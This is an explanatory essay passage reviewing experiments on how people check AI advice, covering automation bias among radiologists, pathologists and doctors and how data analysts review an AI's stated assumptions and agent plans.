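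Reminding users that they are responsible for the final decision doesn't seem to help either. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring in which such reminders didn't help, but showing ratings of each candidate on several factors instead of one overall score did. This makes sense, because a manager can compare "five years' experience" with a CV, but has nothing to compare "3.8 out of 5" with.

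An AI could also flag the answers it is unsure of, or decline to give them. In principle, this could reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance by showing people which answers to check. But like routing, it fails when the AI is confident and wrong. People also lose good answers when the AI flags or declines questions it would have got right, just as they do when they wrongly reject its answers.

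Another worry is that an AI that sometimes admits ignorance will seem more reliable when it does answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) tested for this effect and didn't find it. People whose AI sometimes declined to answer rated its definite answers as no more confident than the other groups did. All groups rated the AI's made-up answers as less confident than its genuine ones, so they detected some difference. But the ratings measured how confident the AI seemed, and a person can notice that an answer sounds unsure and still use it.

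### Money and feedback

Shaw and Nave got their best result by paying people for right answers and giving them feedback. In their third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Among people who asked the chatbot, rejection of its wrong answers rose from 20% to 42%, and acceptance of its right answers rose from 88% to 92%. Over-reliance and under-reliance both fell, which suggests that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have rejected more of both.

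The result looks less impressive next to what the same people could do on a puzzle without the chatbot:

| Puzzles solved | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |
| Chatbot set to be right | 69% | 81% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 31% | 46% |

Wrong advice from the chatbot reduced the share of puzzles people solved by about 12 percentage points without payment, and by about 19 with payment and feedback. People given payment and feedback worked harder and got better at the puzzles, but wrong advice hurt their performance at least as much. They also got no overall benefit from the chatbot, solving 63% of the puzzles with it and 64% without it. These comparisons are rough because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, but they suggest that payment and feedback mostly improved people's own reasoning, which then made them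 better at checking the AI.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. The film experiments help a little because they used money alone. Payment raised the share of right answers by five to seven percentage points among people with access to the AI. It also raised the share of questions they declined by six points in two experiments, but had no significant effect on that share in a third. When people could choose whether to ask the AI, those with money at stake asked less often. In one experiment, they asked it for help on about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Because the AI was nearly always wrong, asking it less was always the better policy, so these experiments can't show whether payment also makes people reject good advice.

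Relying on payment alone would therefore be a mistake, and immediate feedback is hard to provide at work. A hospital needs a doctor to check an AI's diagnoses because it doesn't know at once whether they are right. But it can mix in old cases with known outcomes and show the doctor her results on those.

### Giving less advice

Another approach is to change when the AI gives advice. Forbes India's *Designing AI that keeps human decision-makers in mind* describes an experiment by Spiess and McLaughlin in which people made 25 simulated hiring decisions. One group got a recommendation every time, another got none, and a third got recommendations only where a person was likely to be unsure or wrong. The third group made the most accurate decisions.

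The method limits over-reliance by giving people fewer chances to follow bad advice on decisions they would have got right alone. It should also limit under-reliance if people pay more attention to advice when it is rare. But the designer must know in advance where people go wrong, which requires records of past decisions and their outcomes. People may also mistake a case without a recommendation for an easy one.

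An AI can also hold back the answer and help the person find it. A study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests why this might be worthwhile. For four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were genuine, sometimes with an assistant based on GPT-4o and sometimes without. According to Inc. Russia, the assistant made them 21% more accurate while they used it, but by the last week their performance without it had dropped by 15.3%. About a quarter were sure their skills were improving when the results suggested otherwise.

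The researchers found that an AI that asks guiding questions helps people more in the long run than one that gives the answer immediately. The study was small and short, so it is weak evidence for redesigning anything. But if the effect is real, giving people answers weakens their skills, as Bainbridge feared would happen to plant operators, and trials that last an afternoon will not detect that loss.

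## Doctors: checking an AI's diagnosis and being checked by one

The people in the film and puzzle experiments had no special training in the questions they answered. A hospital that asks doctors to review an AI's diagnoses relies on their training to make them better reviewers. Experiments with doctors suggest that expertise helps, but wrong suggestions still mislead many experts.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

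One of the best-known experiments predates doctors' use of current language models. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

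| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but more experienced radiologists did much better when it was wrong, presumably because they had a firmer reading of their own to compare it with. Even so, the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the scans that came with wrong suggestions.

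The drop from about 80% to 20% doesn't show how much harm the suggestions did because, as Diagnostic Imaging reports, the researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists reading without the AI. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of those 12 scans correctly alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points, not 60. The simulated AI was also wrong on 30% of the 40 scans, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a system with that error rate.

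A smaller experiment included the missing comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at scans of blood vessels in the brain with and without an AI that sometimes raised false alarms. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers called the vessels normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers, one or two unusual people could have produced this pattern, but it matches the mammogram results. Hospitals that have junior doctors check the AI to save senior doctors' time may be relying on the people it misleads most easily.

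### Pathologists and AIs that make their own mistakes

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used suggestions from a working AI instead of invented ones. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated again with the AI's estimates shown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

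The experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so it matters which side of that line an estimate falls on. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with the AI (7%), an expert who had been on the right side followed the AI to the wrong one. In 29, an expert followed it from the wrong side to the right one. So the AI improved the average estimate without clearly improving the decision that depends on it. (The difference between 38 and 29 is small enough to be chance.)

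The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't show how often people followed wrong advice. Also, nobody repeated the task without the AI, and a person who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give estimates on different sides of the cutoff anyway.

For half the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown. They followed the AI to the wrong side 19 times out of 280 with the countdown and 19 times out of 280 without it. In those cases, their average error was 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues also found that the experts moved somewhat further towards the AI's figure under time pressure. With only 19 cases in each group, the difference in average error is uncertain, and a countdown is not much like the pressure of a long list of patients.

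When an AI is rarely wrong, the main problem can be that doctors rely on it too little. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). Seeing its answer led pathologists to correct a wrong diagnosis in 477 readings and to change a right one to a wrong one in 32. Adding up the trial's counts shows that pathologists with the AI were right in about 91% of readings, while the AI was right in almost 98%. In at least 340 readings, the pathologists gave a wrong diagnosis although the AI's was right. Relying on the AI too little therefore led to far more wrong diagnoses in this trial than relying on it too much.

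### Language models as advisers

Language models can discuss a whole case, including the patient's history and which tests to order. In 2024, Goh and colleagues tested whether doctors reason better with access to GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some researchers suggested that the doctors didn't know how to question the model well.

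*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on testing language models as a source of second opinions, reports more encouraging results from Goh and colleagues' next trial. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patients' care than doctors without it, though they took longer. They still did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

These trials show that doctors can fail to benefit from good advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested how well doctors cope with bad advice. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could look at ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

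Doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with the flawed set averaged 73%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so about 30% of those assigned the flawed set may not have seen the errors.

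The trial shows that 20 hours of training were not enough to protect doctors from serious errors, much as Skitka's lesson on automation errors only partly protected her flight crews. It can't show that the training was useless, because every doctor had taken it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy on 72 doctors who had also had AI training. Three of the six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 again contained planted errors. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with an accuracy rating produced by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence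 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result may not carry over to ChatGPT's own mistakes. People deliberately inserted the errors in the trial, so the three models weren't especially likely to make the same ones. If ChatGPT itself misreads a difficult case, similar models may misread it the same way and show a green light. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from the effect of the accuracy statement.

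### Does an explanation help a radiologist reject a wrong diagnosis?

Another possible remedy is to show the doctor why the AI chose its answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists and 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

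Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation were right 12 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. The other two formats produced smaller gains that could have been due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right.

Their figures on wrong diagnoses only weakly support this explanation. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 about 30% of the time when it came with steps, and 25% to 31% of the time when it came with almost no explanation. With the list, they gave GPT-4's wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. So the steps did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting wrong diagnoses, and the list seems to have made them worse, perhaps because five named possibilities seem to cover everything worth considering. These figures rest on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format,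 and the cases were not all the same across formats.

GPT-4 was also right more often when it had to write out the steps: in 80% of cases, against 75% for the bare answer and 65% for the first item on the list. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of the steps disappeared. Radiologists were right 94% of the time with the steps, 96% with the list and 90% with the bare answer. The researchers note that this comparison drops the cases where GPT-4's help differed most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the steps. Even so, part of the benefit probably came from better advice rather than better checking by the radiologists.

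### The same mistake with and without the AI

Like the puzzle-solvers, doctors who agree with an AI's wrong answer might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to measure this. Thirteen family doctors in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all 260 consultations and suggested diagnoses and questions, but in 120 of them, chosen at random, the doctor didn't see its suggestions.

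When the AI's main suggestion was wrong and visible to the doctor, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the suggestion was wrong but hidden, the first diagnosis matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). So most of the matches with visible wrong suggestions may have been doctors and the AI independently making the same mistake. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from slightly below zero to 37, so the trial can't establish whether the AI caused any over-reliance, or how much.

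The assistant helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment, their list included the right one in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. The gain for the first diagnosis on the list was less certain. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% (35 seconds) longer.

The doctors without the assistant weren't allowed to look anything up, so the trial doesn't compare the assistant with the references a doctor would normally have. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest quarter of cases and to do slight harm on the easiest quarter. However, the researchers defined a hard case as one that doctors often got wrong without the assistant. Some cases will have been counted as hard only because those doctors happened to do badly on them, and the doctors with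 the assistant would have done better on these cases even if it had no effect.

### Who should answer first?

Doctors who make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may be better at resisting a wrong suggestion, or they may cling to their own mistake. In a randomised trial, Everett and colleagues compared having the AI give the first opinion with having it give the second. According to *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with either order than with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that doctor and AI together beat the AI alone. A hospital can therefore reasonably try either order, but these results don't show which one leaves doctors better at catching the AI's errors.

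Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software which found that suggestions helped doctors before they had formed a hypothesis, but hardly at all afterwards. Late suggestions can help a lot, however. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered multiple-choice dermatology questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing those of a language model that searched medical texts and cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

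The paper reports enough counts to fill in the same table as for the invented doctor and her 100 files. Each of the 736 decisions is one doctor answering one question:

| | Right, of the 644 the AI gets right | Right, of the 92 the AI gets wrong | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 644 | 0 | 644 (88%) |
| Doctors alone | 473 | 48 | 521 (71%) |
| Doctors after seeing the AI's answer | 577 | 31 | 608 (83%) |
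| Perfect choice between the two | 644 | 48 | 692 (94%) |

The real doctors showed much the same pattern as the invented one. Their total score rose after they saw the AI's answers, but their accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong fell from 52% to 34%, even though they had answered first. They also did worse than the AI alone, mainly because they often kept a wrong answer when the AI's was right. No group saw the AI's answer first, so the experiment can't show whether that order would have been better or worse.

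The citations strongly influenced which answers the doctors accepted. Before deciding, each doctor judged whether the cited sources supported the AI's answer. When doctors were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have read the sources more generously. Checking citations is what a careful reviewer would do, and here it usually helped, because answers that seemed supported were more often right. The danger is a wrong answer that a source seems to support, because the doctor has then done a check and feels entitled to stop.

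### When the AI reviews the doctor

The doctor can also make the diagnosis and have an AI check it for mistakes. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, has tried a language model that flags possible errors during the visit, so the doctor can still ask another question or order a test.

False alarms are the main practical difficulty, and because doctors are usually right, an AI that checks them needs a very low false-alarm rate. Sánchez cites an estimate that about 5% of outpatient diagnoses in the United States are wrong. At that rate, a clinic with 1,000 visits has about 50 errors. If an AI flags 40 of them but also flags 10% of the 950 correct diagnoses, the doctors get 135 alerts, of which 95 are false. They could reasonably start to dismiss alerts quickly, and would then dismiss some of the 40 real ones. If the AI flagged only 2% of the correct diagnoses, there would be 59 alerts,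 and about two-thirds would be real.

Alerts can also be inaccurate. Sánchez describes a sepsis alert system already in use in hospitals that scored 0.63 in an outside evaluation, meaning that, given one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, it ranks the first as higher-risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Routine use had not revealed how unreliable it was. A doctor may spot a single absurd alert, but she sees too few cases to tell that a system is poor overall.

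### Sweden's breast-screening trial

In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial assigned women at random to this arrangement or to one in which an AI's risk score decided how many radiologists read the scan. This is partly routing and partly checking, since the AI takes over some of the second reader's job. Sánchez reports the main results, which cover 105,934 women:

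| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The programme found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If that figure counts each reading of a scan, nearly nine in ten scans in the AI group had a single reader.

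It is less clear how much women benefit from having the extra cancers found. Screening with the AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the other extra cancers may have been ones that the next screening would have found in time, and some might never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so it can't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

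MASAI also tested a whole arrangement rather than how well anyone checks. Its results don't show how often a radiologist caught a cancer that the AI had scored as low-risk, or how often she overruled a correct score.

### Cancers the AI doesn't mark

A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham measured how well mammogram readers find the cancers an AI misses. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), ten readers read 60 mammograms on their own, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Students in Skitka's flight simulator had made the same kind of omission error.

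Eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers hardly changed how they looked at these scans. They fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and held it for an average of 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences were statistically significant, but they seem too small to explain why readers missed so many more cancers. Perhaps the readers looked at the right place and, because the AI had not marked it, decided it was harmless. If so, telling radiologists to look at the whole scan won't fix the problem.

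False marks, by contrast, did not mislead these readers. On scans where the AI marked something harmless, they correctly cleared the woman in 39% of readings with the AI and 21% without it. In one example, six of the ten readers wanted to recall a healthy woman when they read her scan without the AI, but only two did when the AI marked three areas and gave each a suspicion score of 35% or less. The low scores may have reassured them. In the aneurysm experiment, false alarms did sway inexperienced readers, so how an AI presents a mark may matter as much as whether it makes one.

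The Nottingham test set contained 40 cancers in 60 scans, and the AI had missed 14 of them. In ordinary screening, the extra cancers an AI helps radiologists find can outweigh the ones they overlook because the AI missed them. This may explain why the AI didn't lead to more missed cancers in MASAI, even though fewer radiologists read each scan. MASAI is the better guide to whether a screening programme should use such a system, though its margin of error allows for up to 18% more cancers between screenings. The Nottingham experiment is more useful for judging how often radiologists catch cancers the AI misses, which seems to be much less often than their unaided performance would suggest.

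### Comparing the two directions

In the example of the invented doctor and her 100 files, if the AI proposes every diagnosis, she has to find its 20 errors with nothing to show her where they are. If she instead diagnoses every file first and the AI flags the ones on which it disagrees, she gets 26 flags, 18 on files where the AI is right and eight on files where she is. If she can always tell who is right, she reaches the ceiling of 88.

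This concentrates her effort where it can make a difference, but it has two drawbacks. She has to make all 100 diagnoses herself, so the hospital saves none of her time. And on the 12 files where she and the AI are both wrong, she sees no flag and may take that as confirmation. The same thing seems to have happened in the dermatology experiment. In 44 of the 736 decisions, the doctor and the AI were both wrong at first, and by the paper's counts, doctors corrected none of them.

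Who diagnoses first also affects the consequences of a missed error. If the AI proposes a diagnosis and the doctor misses its error, the patient gets a wrong diagnosis that the doctor might never have made. If the doctor diagnoses first and the AI fails to flag her mistake, the patient is no worse off than without the AI, provided she worked as carefully as she would have alone. The Nottingham readers didn't have to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's marks, so their results are a poor guide to whether doctors stay as careful when they expect a check. A fair test would have doctors record their diagnoses before any check, and compare the accuracy of those who know an AI will check them with that of those who expect no check.

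Each direction of checking also suits different mistakes. A doctor can catch an AI's error caused by a gap in the record, because she can examine a leg that the notes don't mention. An AI can't account for the leg unless somebody tells it, but it can compare every diagnosis with every blood result without getting tired. A hospital that can run both checks has reason to use the AI to catch slips and forgotten tests, and to have the doctor question whether the record is complete.

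### What happens to doctors' own skill

Both kinds of checking depend on doctors who can still diagnose without help. The most direct evidence on whether they keep that skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible adenomas on the live video. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Most of the extra adenomas were small, and the trial didn't measure whether fewer patients developed cancer.

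Another study compared colonoscopies done without the software, before and after doctors began using it routinely. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Bainbridge's account of plant operators would predict this drop. But this is a single comparison, and a change in the patients, the workload or the choice of which procedures to do without the software could have produced the same drop. Sánchez treats it as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right.

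Even if the fall in unaided detection is real, patients may be better off while the software is running, because the gain in the trial was larger than this loss. The loss matters when the software is unavailable or misses an adenoma. Bainbridge's remedy is regular practice by hand, but a patient whose doctor practises without the software may leave with an adenoma that it would have found. Doctors could avoid that risk by practising on recorded procedures with known findings, which would also let a hospital check whether their unaided detection is getting worse.

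## Data analysts: reviewing an AI's stated assumptions and plans

When a data analyst asks an AI for "average sales per shop", the request can mean several things, and the AI has to pick one before calculating anything. The analyst and the AI may therefore have different questions in mind, whereas a doctor and an AI that disagree about a blood clot are answering the same one.

### Two blank cells

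Suppose a company has ten shops. Eight each report sales of 100 for the day, and the cells for the other two are blank. The AI will calculate average sales of 80 if it counts the blanks as zero (800 ÷ 10), or 100 if it leaves those two shops out (800 ÷ 8). The code runs either way, and both figures look reasonable.

If the two shops were closed, they sold nothing and 80 is right. If they were open and their managers forgot to send in the figures, 100 is probably the better estimate. The spreadsheet doesn't show why the cells are blank, so somebody has to find out. An AI that is better at arithmetic or programming would still have to guess.

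If the two shops were open and the AI reports only an average of 80, the analyst has a silent defect, because the error passes every check she sees. If the AI adds "I counted blank cells as zero sales", she has a stated assumption, meaning a choice the AI tells her it made where her request left a gap. She can then check whether the shops were open, which may take one phone call, instead of searching the code for a mistake she doesn't suspect.

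She could have written a fuller request only if she already knew about the blanks, and people often learn what is in their data by analysing it. Specifying every detail in advance would also require her to do much of the work of writing the program herself.

### How many choices the AI makes

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an assumption as implicit if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also satisfy the request but change the code's behavior on at least one input. An example is counting blanks as zero when the request doesn't say how to handle them.

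Wu's collection of 180 short programming tasks averages 3.8 implicit assumptions per task, in programs that average about 11 lines. One task is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. A seven-line solution returns the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, and it assumes that only one pair will fit. If no pair fits, it returns an empty list, where another program might raise an error. It also uses extra memory to save time.

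The figure of 3.8 may be too low, because GPT-4o wrote the lists of assumptions and may have left some out. Two developers checked the lists for only 30 of the 180 tasks, and agreed that 110 of the 111 assumptions were genuine. So GPT-4o rarely invented an assumption, but the check is much weaker evidence about how many it missed.

Wu's tool has a model list the assumptions in a piece of code so that a programmer can inspect and change them. The lists are useful but incomplete. Wu scored them with F1, which combines the share of real assumptions a list includes with the share of its entries that are real. A perfect list scores 1. When an entry had to name the same decision as the reference list, the best combination of openly available models scored 0.66. GPT-4o scored 0.81, but it had written the reference lists.

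Some entries described things the code didn't do. One listed an assumption that login tokens expire after an hour, when the code had no expiry. The models also did worse on security, but only five of the 676 assumptions concerned it, so those scores are very uncertain. Unnoticed choices can do the most damage in security, and a program that stores passwords with an outdated method can still pass all its functional tests.

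### Assumptions the analyst can edit

Wu tested the lists but not how well people review them. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues had already introduced assumptions that the user can edit and tested them with people who analyse data.

In an initial study, 15 data analysts used ChatGPT with a plugin that ran its code. Of the 301 prompts they wrote, 36 (12%) corrected an assumption the AI had made. That counts only the assumptions they noticed. They often had to read the AI's code to work out what it had assumed, and the average reply contained 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation. As the conversations grew, the analysts lost track of earlier assumptions and asked for an undo button.

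The researchers then built two tools on GPT-4 Turbo. The step-by-step tool divides an analysis into small steps and shows the assumptions behind each one before writing its code. The phase-by-phase tool shows all its assumptions about the data and the desired result, then a plan for the whole task, and then the code. In both, the user can edit the assumptions, and the tool writes the code from the edited version. A third tool, an ordinary chat, lists its assumptions but doesn't let the user edit them, and then writes all the code at once.

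Eighteen people proficient in Python did two tasks with each tool. The researchers had altered the tasks so that the AI always made two mistakes unless the user intervened. For example, the AI had to find the best-rated Nivea products in a shop's data, but it failed to recognise that Nivea has several sub-brands. The researchers told participants that finding the mistakes was their job.

People felt more in control with the two new tools and found it easier to verify the results, but task success and time did not differ significantly. Success is a poor measure of reviewing here because an experimenter pointed out any remaining mistakes when a participant said a task was finished. With this help, participants completed 101 of the 108 tasks.

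A more informative measure is how often participants said they had finished when a mistake remained. This happened 31 times: 13 with the chat, 10 with the phase-by-phase tool and 8 with the step-by-step tool, out of 36 tasks each. The differences favour the new tools but could easily be due to chance, and an experiment with 18 people could miss a worthwhile improvement. The experiment tested whether people review assumptions better when they can edit them and see them in stages. It can't show whether stating assumptions helps, because all three tools stated them.

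Being able to edit the AI's assumptions may encourage analysts to be more critical. One participant reported tending to go along with the chat's fixed assumptions instead of questioning them. But another felt less need to validate the step-by-step tool's result after inspecting each step. This person could miss an error in how the steps fit together if each step looked fine on its own.

A newer experiment, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), found a similar gap between how reviewing feels and what it achieves. It tested a display that sets out a task's requirements and the assumptions of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little instruction between them. People using the display found errors faster and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Faster checking is valuable, but extra confidence without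 extra accuracy is a risk because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again.

### Plans that look sound

An agent may also show its plan before it starts, which gives the user a chance to stop a mistake before it has consequences. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people use that chance. The 248 participants worked with an agent built on GPT-3.5, an old and weak model by current standards, on six simulated everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could supervise each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither.

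The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5. Three of the original plans had flaws and three were perfect. Before the agent carried out a plan, each participant said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Participants in the two groups that couldn't edit the plans were about as likely to distrust a perfect plan as a flawed one. Averaged across those groups, they distrusted each kind about 13% of the time.

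Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake, because the agent sometimes got the right result anyway:

| Task | Score of the original plan | Right, no involvement | Right, user edits the plan | Right, user supervises | Right, user does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
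| Alarms | 5 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Return flight | 5 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The currency task is the clearest case of a plausible but wrong plan. The user wanted two trades, but the plan put both in a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it left out a trade every time. Of the people who couldn't edit this plan, 80% to 89% trusted it. The tutorial covered the one-action rule, but someone who checked only that the plan mentioned both trades would have found nothing missing.

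Editing raised the success rate on that task from zero to between 10% and 13%, so most people who could edit the plan still didn't fix it. On the alarm task, the plan was already perfect, and editing made the results significantly worse. When half the plans are sound and few people can tell which ones, editing can easily make results worse overall.

Supervising the agent's actions made a clear difference only on the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervisors could compare the two on the screen, and the success rate rose from 6% to 23%, though more than three-quarters of the people who only supervised still ended up with the wrong trip.

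Current agents should make fewer of these mistakes, though people haven't necessarily become better at spotting the ones that remain, and a more capable model may well write flawed plans that are even more convincing. But real users spending their own money may check more carefully than people in a simulation who earned five pence for each good plan or correct result.

### Putting the choices to the programmer as questions

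An AI can also ask the user to make the choices it would otherwise write into a plan. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes Aporia, a programming assistant that does this. The programmer describes a goal, and Aporia asks yes-or-no questions about how the program should behave, such as whether to hide reviewers' names from a paper's authors. Each question comes with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. Aporia keeps the answers in an editable list, turns each one into a set of automated tests and writes the program only when the programmer tells it to.

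Fourteen programmers used Aporia for one task and Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, for another. Claude Code wrote a plan for them to review. Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tasks involved a website for managing conference papers, and both left much unspecified. In one, the programmer had to restrict who could see which details of a paper.

With Aporia, programmers made about three times as many decisions overall and 13.5 times as many in response to a question from the AI. (The researchers had to divide people's messages to Claude Code into separate decisions themselves, so the first figure depends on their judgement.)

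After each task, the programmers described from memory what their program did, and Kasibatla and colleagues compared the descriptions with the code. One programmer wrote that users unconnected with a paper could see nothing, but the code let them open the paper itself. Mistaken beliefs like this made up 4.7% of the rules people described with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code. People described 10 or 11 rules each, so the average was about 0.5 mistaken beliefs per person with Aporia and 1.3 with Claude Code.

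That is the best evidence here that a tool can give people a more accurate picture of an AI's choices. However, the experiment didn't measure whether the rules were good, and a programmer can accurately understand a bad rule. Aporia also differed from Claude Code in several ways at once, so the improvement may have come more from the list of decisions than from the questions. Ten of the programmers said the list helped them keep track of what they had decided.

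Programmers didn't always think about the questions, either. One admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. The same person added a rule to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors, although the website had no data on mentoring or funding. Four programmers found some of the questions irrelevant. Most of the group liked the questions and the list, but few read the automatic tests closely, so in practice the tests were mostly a check the AI ran on itself.

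### When people can review assumptions well

These experiments compared whole tools, so they can't isolate what makes an assumption easy or hard to review. Most of the conditions below are therefore inferences from what participants did and said, and only two have been partly tested.

The reviewer needs to know the relevant facts. A regional manager may know that two cells are blank because both shops closed for repairs, which an expert statistician may have no way of guessing. This is an inference, because none of the experiments compared reviewers with and without the relevant knowledge, but it fits the mammogram results, in which experienced radiologists resisted more of the wrong suggestions. Technical knowledge matters too. One participant in the experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues asked the AI about a function in its code and learned that the code was replacing missing values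 with the word "Unknown", which was not what the task needed.

An assumption also has to be concrete enough to be wrong. An analyst can check "I counted two blank cells as zero" but not "I handled missing values appropriately". In one quiz from *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), an experiment on reviewing AI plans, people consider which assumptions an AI's plan for analysing customer reviews relies on. One option is that the reviews can be sorted into meaningful themes, which hardly anyone would dispute. Another is that the points customers mention most often matter most to them. A product manager could reasonably reject this, since a rare fault might be dangerous. The importance of concreteness is also an inference, but it has some support. Kazemitabaar's participants complained that plans didn't explain how the AI would calculate something,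 and they ran the code to find out.

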